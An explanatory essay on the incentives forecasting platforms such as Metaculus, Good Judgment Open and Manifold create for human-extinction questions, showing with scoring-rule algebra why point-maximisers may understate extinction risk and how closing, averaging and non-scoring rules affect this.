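# Points, play money and reputation as incentives for forecasting human extinction

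## How do forecasting platforms ask about extinction, and what do they offer in return?

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect probabilities for future events from anyone who signs up, and score those forecasts once the outcome is known. Most of their questions, such as those about elections, ceasefires or the price of oil, can be answered within months or a few years. A few are about human extinction. One of these, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), has been on the platform Metaculus since 12 November 2017. Users can answer it until 2 January 2100, and about 1,800 had done so by October 2025.

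A Metaculus user answers in a few seconds by dragging a slider to a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%, and can change it as often as they like until the question closes. In return, Metaculus offers a score, a place in its rankings and the chance of a medal. It offers cash only in tournaments, which it often runs with a nonprofit or a government agency. jzima's question has subject labels (technology, nuclear risks, pandemics) but no tournament, so it presumably carries no prize money.

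The site combines individual answers into a *community prediction*, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Outsiders tend to quote this figure, which stood at 1% in October 2025.

Every question also has a *closing* date, after which nobody can enter or change a forecast, and a *resolution* date, when somebody declares the answer and forecasters receive their scores. These dates matter more for extinction than for oil prices. On jzima's question both fall on the same day. lbiii's (2024) narrower question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, closes on 1 January 2100 and resolves on 1 July, which presumably gives someone half a year to count. Both are *extinction questions*, meaning that they resolve Yes if humanity dies out, or falls below a stated tiny number, by a given date. lbiii's question could resolve Yes with a few thousand people still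 alive who might care about their scores. But only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus, so a Yes would require a surviving administrator and a working server.

### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* opens with the most obvious one, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens. This rule doesn't work, as one roll of a fair die shows.

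Suppose the question is whether the die will land on six. The forecaster knows the chance is one in six, about 17%. They could enter 17%, 5% or 30%. The first column of scores below shows each forecast's score under the naive rule, averaged over the six faces. The 5% forecast scores highest, even though the forecaster knows it is wrong.

| Stated chance of a six | Naive score | Log score | Brier score (lower is better) |
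|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.153 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.157 |

The other two columns do not have this defect, and a forecast of 17% does best in both. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where Yes is 1 and No is 0.

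Stating the probability one believes gives the best expected score under both the log and Brier rules, whatever that probability is, not only in the die example. Let *q* be the probability a forecaster believes and *p* the one they state. Their expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, where the score is highest. The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², with slope 2(*p* − *q*), so it is lowest at *p* = *q*, and lower Brier scores are better. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

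Both sums add the score in the Yes case to the score in the No case, which is valid only if a point is worth the same in each. This condition is easy to miss because it almost always holds. When forecasting a die roll, for example, a point won on a six is worth as much as a point won on a two.

### What the platforms pay

The platforms offer four quite different kinds of reward. Two platforms have changed theirs in recent years, so older complaints do not always apply.

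Metaculus bases its scores on the log score. It publishes a Baseline score, which compares a forecaster with a 50% guess, and a Peer score, which compares them with everyone else on the question. Both are averaged over time, so a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands. The "Metaculus points" that people argued about until late 2023 are obsolete, although the site still calculates them. According to its *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus also gives gold medals to the top 1% of forecasters in a category, silver to the next 1% and bronze to the next 3%.

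The platform awards accuracy medals by period, and a question counts only toward the shortest period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close. For jzima's question, that period runs at least from 2017 through 2099, or 83 years. The platform awards medals for writing questions every year, based on how many forecasters an author's questions drew that year. So jzima can earn credit for the extinction question now, but the people answering it can't yet earn credit for accuracy.

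In tournaments where Metaculus pays cash, a forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, so a forecaster with twice another's total receives four times as much money. Forecasters with negative totals receive nothing, and since June 2025 Metaculus has not paid out shares under $50.

Good Judgment Open, or GJ Open, rewards forecasters with rank. It grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research project on the forecasting skill of crowds. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, its version of the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every answer option, Yes and No alike. A 70% forecast of something that happens therefore scores 0.09 on each option, or 0.18 in total, and the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. For its leaderboards, GJ Open subtracts the crowd's median score from the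 user's and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the user had a forecast standing. A negative result means the user did better than the median.

The larger reward on GJ Open is the chance to become a "Superforecaster". Good Judgment recruits Superforecasters partly from the site, and Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, gave the entry requirement as a place in the top 2% with more than 100 forecasts. They also noted that GJ Open and its sister sites rarely run a question for longer than two years. An extinction question to 2100 would therefore fit poorly there, and GJ Open is more relevant here as a clear example of reputation used as an incentive than as a host for such questions.

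Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. New users get 1,000 *mana* to spend on Yes or No shares, and each correct share pays one mana when the question resolves. The price of a Yes share serves as the market's probability. Users can buy mana with real money but cannot turn it back into cash. The site also ran a sweepstakes programme for a while. Manifold ended it in February 2025, according to Ahmed's *Manifold Predictions Review*, published by a trade site, and Manifold's current rules are consistent with this. The company says traders compete for "social prestige and a sense of progression".

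Anyone can open a market on Manifold, and whoever opens it also resolves it. The site therefore has many extinction markets, and *AI Doom Markets*, a list compiled for people who worry about the subject, collects some of them. One is on whether AI will wipe out all biological life on Earth before 2100. Another, a joke, is on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the applicable markets correctly. It reflects a real problem, since human extinction would kill the person responsible for resolving the market.

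Finally, research tournaments pay money to people the organisers have picked. The best-known one on this subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of extinction from several causes and argued about it. Like Metaculus, the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so they rewarded persuasion, which they could observe at once. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants had monetary incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. For long-range questions, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* similarly suggests scoring forecasters on how well they predict what other forecasters will say, in addition to accuracy.

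### Nobody to pay

On an ordinary question, forecasters do well if they give the actual outcome a high probability and badly if they give it a low one, and they are alive to see the result. If the answer to an extinction question is Yes, no forecaster is left to be rewarded or penalized. If the answer is No, the reward arrives only at the end date. For jzima's question, a user who was twenty when it opened would by then be 102.

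The log score shows most clearly how the incentive to forecast extinction honestly depends on a penalty that applies only when no humans are left. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 1% but considers entering 0.1%. The lower number raises their score by about 0.009 if humanity survives and lowers it by about 2.3 if humanity dies out. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected gain is about 0.009 and the expected loss about 0.023, so entering 1% gives the better expected score. Without the penalty, understating the risk would give a slightly better score. Stating a probability different from the one believed because the reward favours it is called *shading*.

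*Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that traders in prediction markets have a reason to bet No on extinction because a bet on Yes can never win. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck thinks that Manifold's extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls" for roughly the same reason, and adds that holding No is also unattractive because the same mana earns more elsewhere. Both posts argue about what traders should do, without data on what they have done.

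Someone who bets $100 on extinction by 2100 loses the money if they are wrong and cannot collect if they are right, so nobody who thinks it through takes that side. Points may seem to avoid this problem. A forecaster with a bad score on Metaculus loses no money, and nobody has to take the other side of the bet. People also forecast for reasons other than points. Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes, and GJ Open presents itself mainly as a place to practise. If the stakes are this small, honesty or curiosity should outweigh them, and a user who thinks the probability of extinction is 20% can enter 20%.

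The small stakes are probably why extinction questions get sincere answers at all, but they are a rather weak defence of the incentive. Whether a scoring rule is proper depends on how rewards in one outcome compare with rewards in the other, not on their overall size. Dividing every score by a thousand doesn't change the best answer for somebody who cares only about points. Small stakes help only by letting other motives outweigh the points, and those motives then keep the forecast honest. Points that small also do too little to discourage carelessness.

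Points with no cash value may still be a real incentive. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% of CSET-Foretell, a platform that used the same software as GJ Open, on whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against a big technology company by January 2025. A Yes could come soon and would earn him a lot of points. A No could come only years later, by which time, he wrote, "likely, I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". This is one remark by one user, and the incentive he described favours Yes, the outcome he expected to be around for. On an extinction question, the same reasoning would favour No, because nobody would be around to receive points for a correct Yes.

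A proper scoring rule encourages people to enter the probability they believe, but it doesn't address whether they forecast at all or how hard they think first. Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo raised this objection to the old Metaculus points, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A user can spend a week reading about engineered pandemics or ten seconds on a hunch, and the slider accepts either forecast. On a question that resolves next month, the week of reading might affect the user's score. On jzima's question, it would affect the score only in 2100, if at all.

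## What should a point-maximiser say if only survival is ever scored?

Proper scoring rules work only if a point is worth the same after a Yes as after a No. Extinction breaks this condition, and we can work out with a little algebra exactly how that affects a forecaster who cares only about points.

Let *p* be the forecaster's actual probability of extinction, and *r* the probability they report. Let *w* be the value of a point to them if extinction happens, divided by its value if it does not. *w* is 1 for a forecaster who values points equally in both cases, and 0 for one who thinks points would be worthless after extinction because they and everyone who might look at a leaderboard would be dead.

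If S(*r*, Yes) and S(*r*, No) are the scores for reporting *r* under each outcome, the forecaster wants to make this sum as large as possible:

*wp* × S(*r*, Yes) + (1 − *p*) × S(*r*, No)

The two weights, *wp* and 1 − *p*, no longer add up to 1. Dividing both by their total, *wp* + 1 − *p*, repairs that and doesn't change which report comes out best, since the total doesn't depend on *r*. What remains is the ordinary expected score of a different person, who values points equally in both cases and believes that extinction has probability

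*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Under a strictly proper rule, where only an honest report maximises the expected score, that other person should report exactly this number, and so should the original forecaster. The argument doesn't depend on the formula for S, so the answer is the same for the log and Brier scores.

Expressed as odds (the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No), the best report is *w* times the belief. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) derives the same relation for scoring rules in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. The table below applies the relation to four beliefs, with Metaculus's lowest permitted forecast, 0.1%, as the floor.

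| Believed chance of extinction | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.01 | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% (floor) | 0.1% (floor) |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.1% (floor) |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% (floor) |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.1% (floor) |

A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and thinks points would keep a tenth of their value after it should report about 1.1%. If points would keep none of their value (*w* = 0), an optimist and a doomsayer should enter the same number, whatever their beliefs.

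On jzima's question, *w* is zero for anyone who cares only about points. On lbiii's question, it is slightly above zero because a few thousand people could survive the outcome described. But if 5,000 people out of eight billion survive, a given forecaster has about one chance in 1.6 million of being among them, and would probably care little about Metaculus points by then.

The ratio *w* depends only on the value of an *extra* point, not on how bad extinction would be. A forecaster may dread extinction more than anything else, but the dread is the same whichever number they enter, so it cancels when they compare possible reports.

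### Can a better formula fix this?

Meteorologists and economists have the opposite problem, because the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster. If only disasters count, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of six scientists whom an Italian court convicted of manslaughter after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. A higher court acquitted them in 2015.

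A simulation in the same paper shows how strong the effect is. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and another, the exaggerator, adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts, on a scale where the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 outcomes, the exaggerator's average error is about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. Over the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the exaggerator's average error is lower, 1.16 against 1.35. An extinction question has the opposite bias, because forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, so always predicting survival becomes a good strategy.

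Lerch and colleagues also give the general result behind both cases. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the best report for each outcome proportional to that outcome's weight times the forecaster's belief in it. With two outcomes weighted *w* and 1, this gives the formula above.

Their remedy is a family of scoring rules that give some outcomes more weight and remain proper. These rules work for storms and recessions, but they don't help with a yes/no question when extinction has zero weight. The conditional likelihood score gives everyone zero whatever they report. The censored likelihood score becomes the ordinary log score, including the penalty that applies only if extinction happens, when nobody would be left to receive it.

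No other scoring rule would do better at *w* = 0. The forecaster's sum becomes (1 − *p*) × S(*r*, No), so the belief *p* scales the score of every possible report by the same factor. The report that scores highest after survival is therefore best for everyone, however likely they think extinction is. When *w* is above 0, a platform could in principle compensate by multiplying scores after extinction by 1/*w*. For example, if everyone had *w* = 0.1, multiplying scores after a Yes by ten would make honest reporting the best strategy again. But the platform would have to know *w*, which surely differs between forecasters.

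The formula also assumes that forecasters care only about their average score, not the risk of a bad one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how caution distorts reports under a Brier-type rule with a maximum score of 100. An analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and reports 75% scores 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% guarantees a score of 75, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

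On an extinction question, this kind of caution would push a 1% forecast up towards 50%, against the effect of *w*. But it can't make honest forecasting optimal at *w* = 0, because points then have value in only one outcome and there is no risk to avoid.

### What a reported 1% says about belief

Someone reading a platform sees a forecaster's report and wants to infer the forecaster's belief. Rearranging the formula, a reader who knows *w* can divide the reported odds by *w* to get the believed odds.

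Depending on *w*, a report of 1% could come from somebody who finds extinction unlikely or from somebody who is nearly sure of it. The forecaster's actual belief is 1% if *w* is 1, 2% if it is 0.5, 9.2% if it is 0.1, about 50% if it is 0.01, and 91% if it is 0.001.

Seeing more of the forecaster's bets wouldn't distinguish these cases. Every choice among bets depends on the ratio of *wp* to 1 − *p*, so halving *w* and doubling the believed odds of extinction leaves every choice unchanged. Tsakas makes the same point about proper scoring rules in general, where infinitely many beliefs fit any one report, some above it and some below. A belief below the report requires *w* greater than 1. This is hard to imagine for extinction but not for elections, where a partisan may enjoy a prize more if their side has won.

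The floor causes a second loss of information, even if the reader knows *w*. At *w* = 0.1, everyone who thinks the probability of extinction is below about 1% should enter 0.1%. At *w* = 0.01, so should everyone who thinks it is below about 9%. Someone who thinks it is one in a million also has to enter 0.1%.

Tsakas proposes a test that reveals the direction of misreporting but not its size. The experimenter needs an action known to change the chance of the event. For extinction, this might be a donation to pandemic preparedness, which should lower the chance a little. The forecaster then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, the forecaster wins a prize and the donation is made if the coin lands heads, and neither happens if it lands tails. In the second, heads leads only to the prize and tails only to the donation.

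Both tosses make the donation equally likely, so the forecaster's wish for humanity to survive doesn't affect the choice. The choice depends on whether the prize is worth more in a world that survives. If it is, the forecaster will want the prize and the donation to arrive together, and this choice reveals that the probability they reported earlier was lower than the one they believed.

The method could work for an election, but for extinction I expect mostly noise, because the difference in value between the two tosses is proportional to how far the donation moves the probability. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, the forecaster's two options differ in value by less than a billionth of the prize. The prize would also have to arrive after the question resolved, because otherwise the method would measure how much people value a prize now.

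### Fifteen points on Metaculus

Under Metaculus's Baseline score, a user who believes the chance of extinction is 10% and reports it gets 84.8 points if humanity survives. Understating it as 0.1% gets 99.9, the highest Baseline score the site allows on a yes/no question. If humanity dies out, the two reports score −232 and −897. These figures assume that the forecast stands the whole time the question is open.

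Shading therefore gains 15 points, and the penalty that should deter it is 664 points. A gain of 15 is large by the site's standards, close to the median Baseline score on yes/no questions, which Metaculus reported as 17 as of November 2023.

The next table shows each report's average value to this user, weighting the two scores by the user's 10% belief and by *w*.

| Report | Score if humanity survives | Score if it dies out | Average value, *w* = 1 | Average value, *w* = 0.1 | Average value, *w* = 0 |
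|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.8 | −232 | 53.1 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| 1.1% | 98.4 | −551 | 33.5 | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | −897 | 0.2 | 80.9 | 89.9 |

With *w* = 1, the penalty deters shading, because a user who lowers their forecast to the floor loses nearly the whole expected score. The floor has a higher expected score than the honest report only when *w* is below about 0.2.

If forecasters do understate the risk of extinction to gain points, the most pessimistic have the strongest reason to do so. Someone who believes the risk is 1% gains only 1.3 points by reporting 0.1%, while someone who believes it is 50% gains about 100 and someone who believes it is 90% gains 332.

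The best report is the same under the Brier score, but the penalties are smaller. On the scale from 0 to 1, an honest 10% is penalised 0.01 if humanity survives and 0.81 if it doesn't. Good Judgment Open's software takes whole percentages, according to Sempere and Lawsen, so a shader there could enter 0%, with a penalty of 0 if humanity survives and 1 if it doesn't. The floor beats the honest report once *w* falls below about 0.47, a higher threshold than on Metaculus, because the Brier score penalises a confident mistake much less than the logarithmic score does.

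Metaculus's Peer score subtracts the average log score of the other forecasters, which a user's own report can't change. Lowering an extinction forecast from 10% to 0.1% therefore gains 10.4 Peer points if humanity survives, whatever the others report. Their forecasts do affect whether the total is positive. If they all report 1%, a user who honestly reports 10% scores −9.5 if humanity survives and +230 if it dies out. By that user's own probabilities, the honest forecast is worth 14.4 points on average, but the user can only look up the score if humanity survives, in which case it is −9.5.

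Such a user can avoid the 9.5-point loss without lying by not forecasting at all, since Metaculus gives a score of zero to anyone who never forecasts. Pessimists who refuse to understate the risk thus have a reason to stay away, which would lower the community prediction even if everyone who did forecast were honest. The Baseline score doesn't have this effect on someone who believes the risk is 10%, because an honest forecast would earn them 84.8 points.

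### Would anyone bother?

Some Metaculus users have noticed the incentive. A comment on the site about extinction by 2100 recommended that forecasters "assign the lowest possible probability", since they would then earn the most points if humanity survived, and nobody would be interested in the result if it didn't. The commenter labelled the advice pseudo-humorous.

A reader quoted the comment as a warning in an exchange under a June 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post that collected Metaculus's forecasts of global catastrophes. The reader thought that some forecasters took such advice seriously, or were flippant about these questions for other reasons, and that people should be extra careful before deferring to Metaculus on them. The reader also offered the counterargument that Metaculus's errors are visible because it publishes its numbers, while other sources may have larger errors that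 nobody can see. They took this seriously but didn't find it overwhelming.

Another participant replied that the advice made little sense even for someone who wanted points. By 2100 the user would almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus would be gone, or the points would no longer matter, so even the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh so small a benefit. The participant allowed one exception, the pleasure of saying in 2100 that one had predicted survival eighty years earlier.

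When somebody objected that "virtually certain" was a bit strong, the participant put numbers on it:

- a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, from what they called anthropic reasoning, presumably a guess based on how long the site had already lasted
- a 1% chance that the user is alive, from a glance at life tables
- a 15% chance that the user still cares, given the other two, which allows for lost interest, forgetting and senility

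The product of these is 0.009%, or roughly one in 10,000, so the gain of 15 Baseline points is worth about 0.0015 points today. A forecaster could gain as much by entering 50.0005% instead of 50% on an ordinary question that resolves Yes.

A last commenter thought that users were somewhat more likely to be alive than this, because of "big correlated stuff". They didn't elaborate, but the objection is good. Multiplying 6% by 1% assumes that the site's survival and the user's are independent. A future with much longer lives might also be one in which old institutions last, and shading only gains points in futures where humanity has survived. If Metaculus exists in every future in which the user is alive, the first two factors together are 1%, not 0.06%. The estimate then rises to about one in 670, and the gain to 0.02 points. If the user were also certain to care, the gain would still be only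 0.15 points.

So even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, shading on the 2100 question would not be worth the effort. We can also use the formula for *w* to check the claim that a slight concern for accuracy outweighs the points.

Even a very weak preference for being right removes nearly all of the distortion. Suppose a forecaster values a point of accuracy for its own sake, whether or not humanity survives, at 0.0010 of a leaderboard point they could actually enjoy. By the Forum estimate, a leaderboard point awarded if humanity survives to 2100 is worth 0.0001 on the same scale. A point is then worth 0.0010 after extinction and 0.0011 after survival, so *w* is about 0.91. If this forecaster believes the probability of extinction is 10%, their best report is 9.2%.

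That leaves people who shade their forecasts as a joke, or who follow the advice without doing the calculation. Two very active Metaculus users discussed such people on the same Forum. One hoped that those who talked about betting low on extinction were joking, and the other thought that not all of them were, but neither gave a number.

### Nearer dates

The participant who made the one-in-10,000 estimate accepted that the argument for shading may hold to some extent for questions with a shorter horizon. They were unsure whether to discuss shading at all, because warning people about it could also advertise it. They suggested that forecasters should regard shading as a breach of the community's norms and feel bad about doing it.

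will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, provides a case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do. The question closes in January 2036, and its 142 forecasters stood at 2% in a copy from around October 2025. Most of them can expect to be alive in 2036, and Metaculus may well be too. Suppose the chance that a user is alive, can see the score and still cares is one in four. For a user who believes 10%, shading is then worth almost 4 points, about 2,500 times as much as on the 2100 question.

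The small preference for accuracy that protected the 2100 forecast is no longer enough. With leaderboard points worth 0.25 and accuracy still worth 0.001, *w* falls to 0.004, and the best report is the floor. To report 9.2% again, the forecaster would have to value accuracy for its own sake two and a half times as much as a leaderboard point they could enjoy. Many people who forecast unpaid in their spare time probably do, but the argument now depends on forecasters valuing accuracy that much.

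One in four may be too high. The forecaster whom Sempere and Lawsen quote on the antitrust suit expected to lose interest in his points within five years. They conclude that he had stopped reporting his true probabilities and was maximising a different reward. In the formula, his *w* was above 1 because a Yes would be scored sooner. If he had thought a Yes 40% likely and valued a late point at a tenth of an early one, his best report would have been 87%.

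If even a keen forecaster discounts points that fast, an extinction question that closes in ten years gives little reason to shade a forecast downwards either. The incentive would be strongest on questions that close within a year or two. But few people believe that extinction is likely so soon, and someone who puts the probability at 0.5% gains only 0.6 points by entering the lowest forecast allowed. Only forecasters who expect extinction soon, and still want to look good if it doesn't happen, have a substantial motive to shade.

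### Effort

A distant payoff gives forecasters little reason to shade their forecasts, but it also gives them little reason to do research. In an example from Liu and Saona, a rule pays 1 for correctly naming the more likely of two outcomes, and a private assessment raises the chance of being right from one half to three quarters. A risk-neutral forecaster should buy the assessment only if it costs less than 0.25. If the payment were a thousand times smaller, the most they should spend would be too.

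Suppose a Metaculus user puts the chance of extinction at 1% and could spend a week reading about it. The reading has a 1 in 11 chance of raising that estimate to 10% and a 10 in 11 chance of lowering it to 0.1%. If points counted equally in both outcomes, the week would add 2.8 points to the user's expected Baseline score. At *w* = 0, where only survival is scored, it adds nothing, because the user will enter 0.1% whatever they learn.

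For a forecaster who values accuracy at a thousandth of a leaderboard point, a week of reading is worth about 0.003 points. That forecaster will still enter a nearly honest number, because typing 10% takes no longer than typing 0.1%, but has almost no reason to do the reading. Copying the community prediction is quicker, and Sempere and Lawsen thought that a new user who did this thoughtlessly on every question could reach Metaculus's top 100 within a few months under the old points system. On the 2100 question, a copied forecast of 1% would earn 98.6 Baseline points if humanity survives, which is more than an honest forecaster would earn after reading for a week and becoming more worried.

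## What happens when a question closes early or is never scored?

A copied forecast of 1% earns its 98.6 points only if it stays in place for the question's full duration and is scored at the end. Platforms differ on both conditions. jzima's 2100 question accepts forecasts until its end date. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament accepted forecasts about 2100 for only five months. Good Judgment Open (GJ Open) has asked about extinction but announced that it would not score the answers.

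### Open until the end date

Metaculus shows how it averages scores over time with an example question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. A user makes no forecast on day one, then enters 40% on day two, 70% on day three and 80% on day five. The 70% also counts on day four, because a forecast stands until the user changes it. The user's Baseline scores for the five days are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

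If a question resolves before its scheduled close, the remaining days count as zeros in the average. Metaculus calls this *score truncation*. If the five-day question had resolved Yes at the end of day three, the same user would have averaged only 3 points. According to Sempere and Lawsen, new users expressed surprise at earning very few points for being right so often that Metaculus added an entry to its FAQ.

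The zeros prevent users from gaining an advantage by starting with a very high forecast and lowering it later. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes at any time but No only in 2030. Without the zeros, this month's forecast would determine a user's entire score if a landing happened next month, but would be only a small part of a long average if the question resolved No. A user could therefore enter nearly 100% at first and come down later. With the zeros, each day has the same weight whatever happens. Metaculus changed its treatment of early resolutions in an overhaul announced in *New scoring system* (2016), a year before jzima's question opened.

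That question runs for 82 years and its score is averaged over time, so one year's forecast makes up about 1/82 of the score. A user who believes the risk is 10% can gain 15 points by entering 0.1% throughout, but only 0.18 points by understating the risk for one year and being honest for the other 81. Time-averaging doesn't reduce the gain for a user who enters 0.1% and never comes back, because that forecast stays in force.

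It also reduces the reward for research. The week of reading in the earlier example added 2.8 points to a forecaster's expected score if points counted equally in both outcomes. If everyone else learned the same things a year later, the reading would add about 0.03 points. Newcomers are also at a disadvantage because days without a forecast score zero. Somebody who joined the 2100 question in October 2026 had already missed almost nine years and could earn at most about 89 Baseline points.

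Truncation makes each day count equally whether the question resolves Yes or No, but it doesn't make a point worth as much after a Yes as after a No. It therefore doesn't supply the missing penalty on an extinction question.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues argue in *Individual foresight* (2025) that later errors should count more than earlier ones, because information accumulates and a late mistake is less excusable. They compared scoring rules on 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament and recommend a Brier score whose weights rise linearly over time. That may be sensible for an election, but if the weights rose linearly from zero over 82 years, the first year would carry about 0.015% of the total weight. The forecasts people make now would then have almost no effect on their scores.

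Metaculus's *spot score* counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. By default, this is when the site first reveals the community prediction. jzima's question lists a spot scoring time of 13 November 2017, the day after it opened, so anyone who first forecast after that has no spot score on it.

A spot score would make it easier for users to shade their forecasts on the day that counts and report honestly the rest of the time. Under time-averaging, a user who believes extinction is 10% likely gains about 0.0005 points by entering 0.1% for one day. Under a spot score, the user gains the full 15 points if that day is the one that counts, and can enter 10% the next morning.

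Some contests score entrants on a snapshot of their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranks entrants and divides $10,000 among them based on their forecasts as they stood on 17 January. Later changes affect only Metaculus's own leaderboards. This lets people compete without returning to the site every week, but the organizers still have to know the answers before they can pay anyone, so taking a snapshot of an extinction forecast would not bring the payment date forward.

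### Closed decades before the answer

Closing the question altogether does not change the ratio *w* either. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022. Its participants could not change their forecasts for 2100 afterwards, but *w* is the same for those forecasts as for ones that can be edited until the last day.

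When a question closes early, forecasters cannot enter a number that differs from what they believe and correct it later. They must also consider the whole period at once, because they may never be able to change their forecast. But the forecasts go out of date. The tournament's figures on extinction from AI date from a month before the release of ChatGPT, and participants cannot revise them there.

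Leaving a question open avoids this only if people return to it. Old forecasts on Metaculus keep earning points even if the people who made them no longer believe them.

### Never scored

In July 2022 GJ Open opened a set of questions called *Climate Change and the Long-term Future*. Its organisers announced that they would not officially score any of them because of the long time spans. Good Judgment's invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Forecasting climate change and the long term future*, mentioned 22 questions on subjects such as emissions, food prices and deaths from natural disasters.

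Two were *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) and *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2300?* (2022). Both counted climate change as a cause if extinction would not have happened without it, even if something else was the immediate cause. Good Judgment Open posted a first version of the 2100 question on 8 July, with suspension set for 1 October, and a second four days later, with suspension set for 15 October. The notice on each said that forecasts "may be evaluated in the years to come" but would not be scored. An administrator later voided the second version and the 2300 question.

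For someone who cares only about points, an unscored question differs from one scored in 2100. On jzima's question, that person does best by entering the floor, even if the reward is tiny and remote. On the GJ Open questions, no answer earned any points, so even the slightest wish to be honest was enough to decide what to enter.

By ruling out a score, GJ Open removed the incentive for forecasters to shade their forecasts. It also removed a reason to work at the answer, but it lost very little effort because a score due in 78 years offered hardly any incentive. I think this is a good choice for extinction questions, provided that readers know the forecasters were not scored.

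Users could still forecast in the hope that somebody would look back at their forecasts one day, or because they enjoyed the practice. GJ Open also awards one badge for making ten forecasts in a calendar month and another for writing 25 rationales, and the published rules for these badges don't require the questions to be scored. Someone who answered all 22 climate questions in July could have met the monthly target twice over by guessing. Good Judgment considers comments and collegiality as well as accuracy when it recruits Superforecasters.

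Good Judgment's existing Superforecasters were answering the same extinction questions in a separate project. Good Judgment published the results in August 2022 in *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*. According to that report, the Forethought Foundation had turned to Good Judgment for the project, which accompanied the launch of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Fifty-one Superforecasters made 1,377 forecasts and wrote 1,821 extended comments on 22 questions. Ten subject experts commented on the first round, and a "Red Team" of Superforecasters who made no forecasts criticised the reasoning.

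Participants put real work into their comments. One listed six possible causes of extinction by 2100, gave each a probability, and estimated the share of cases that would require climate change. For AI, they put the probability of extinction at 1 in 100 and the share requiring climate change at 1%. Multiplying the two figures for each cause and adding the results gives 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,000. Nobody could score these estimates before 2100, so something other than a score must have motivated the work. But unlike strangers on the public site, these participants were professionals working for a client, and their colleagues were reading their comments.

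Their figures also show how much information a question can lose even when nobody shades their forecast. The aggregate forecast for 2100 was 1%. Nearly all the individual forecasts were between 0 and 1%, with one at 10%. The median "decimal forecast" among those in the 0 to 1% range was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000. For 2300 the aggregate was 3%. Of the 26 people active on that question, 21 were between 0 and 1%, with a median of 0.05%, four were between 2% and 5%, and one was at 55%. Presumably people gave their main forecasts in whole percentages and their decimal forecasts separately.

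Scoring the question promptly would hardly have helped to separate a forecast of 1% from one of 0.00055%. If humanity survives, their scores differ by only 0.0002 on GJ Open's 0-to-2 Brier scale. A forecaster who cared only about the score would have little reason to work out which forecast was right.

### A Brier score that stops at the answer

On ordinary questions, GJ Open averages a user's daily Brier scores over the days when they had an active forecast. It multiplies leaderboard scores by the share of possible days the user covered, which it calls the participation rate. A question about whether something will happen before a certain date generally closes as soon as it happens.

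When a question resolves early, the remaining days are not scored as zeros. If a question meant to last 100 days resolves after ten, a user who forecast on all ten has a participation rate of 100%, and those ten days make up the whole score. If the question runs to the end, the same ten days make up a tenth of the score. Metaculus's zeros prevent users from exploiting this difference, and Sempere and Lawsen prove that the difference makes the rule improper.

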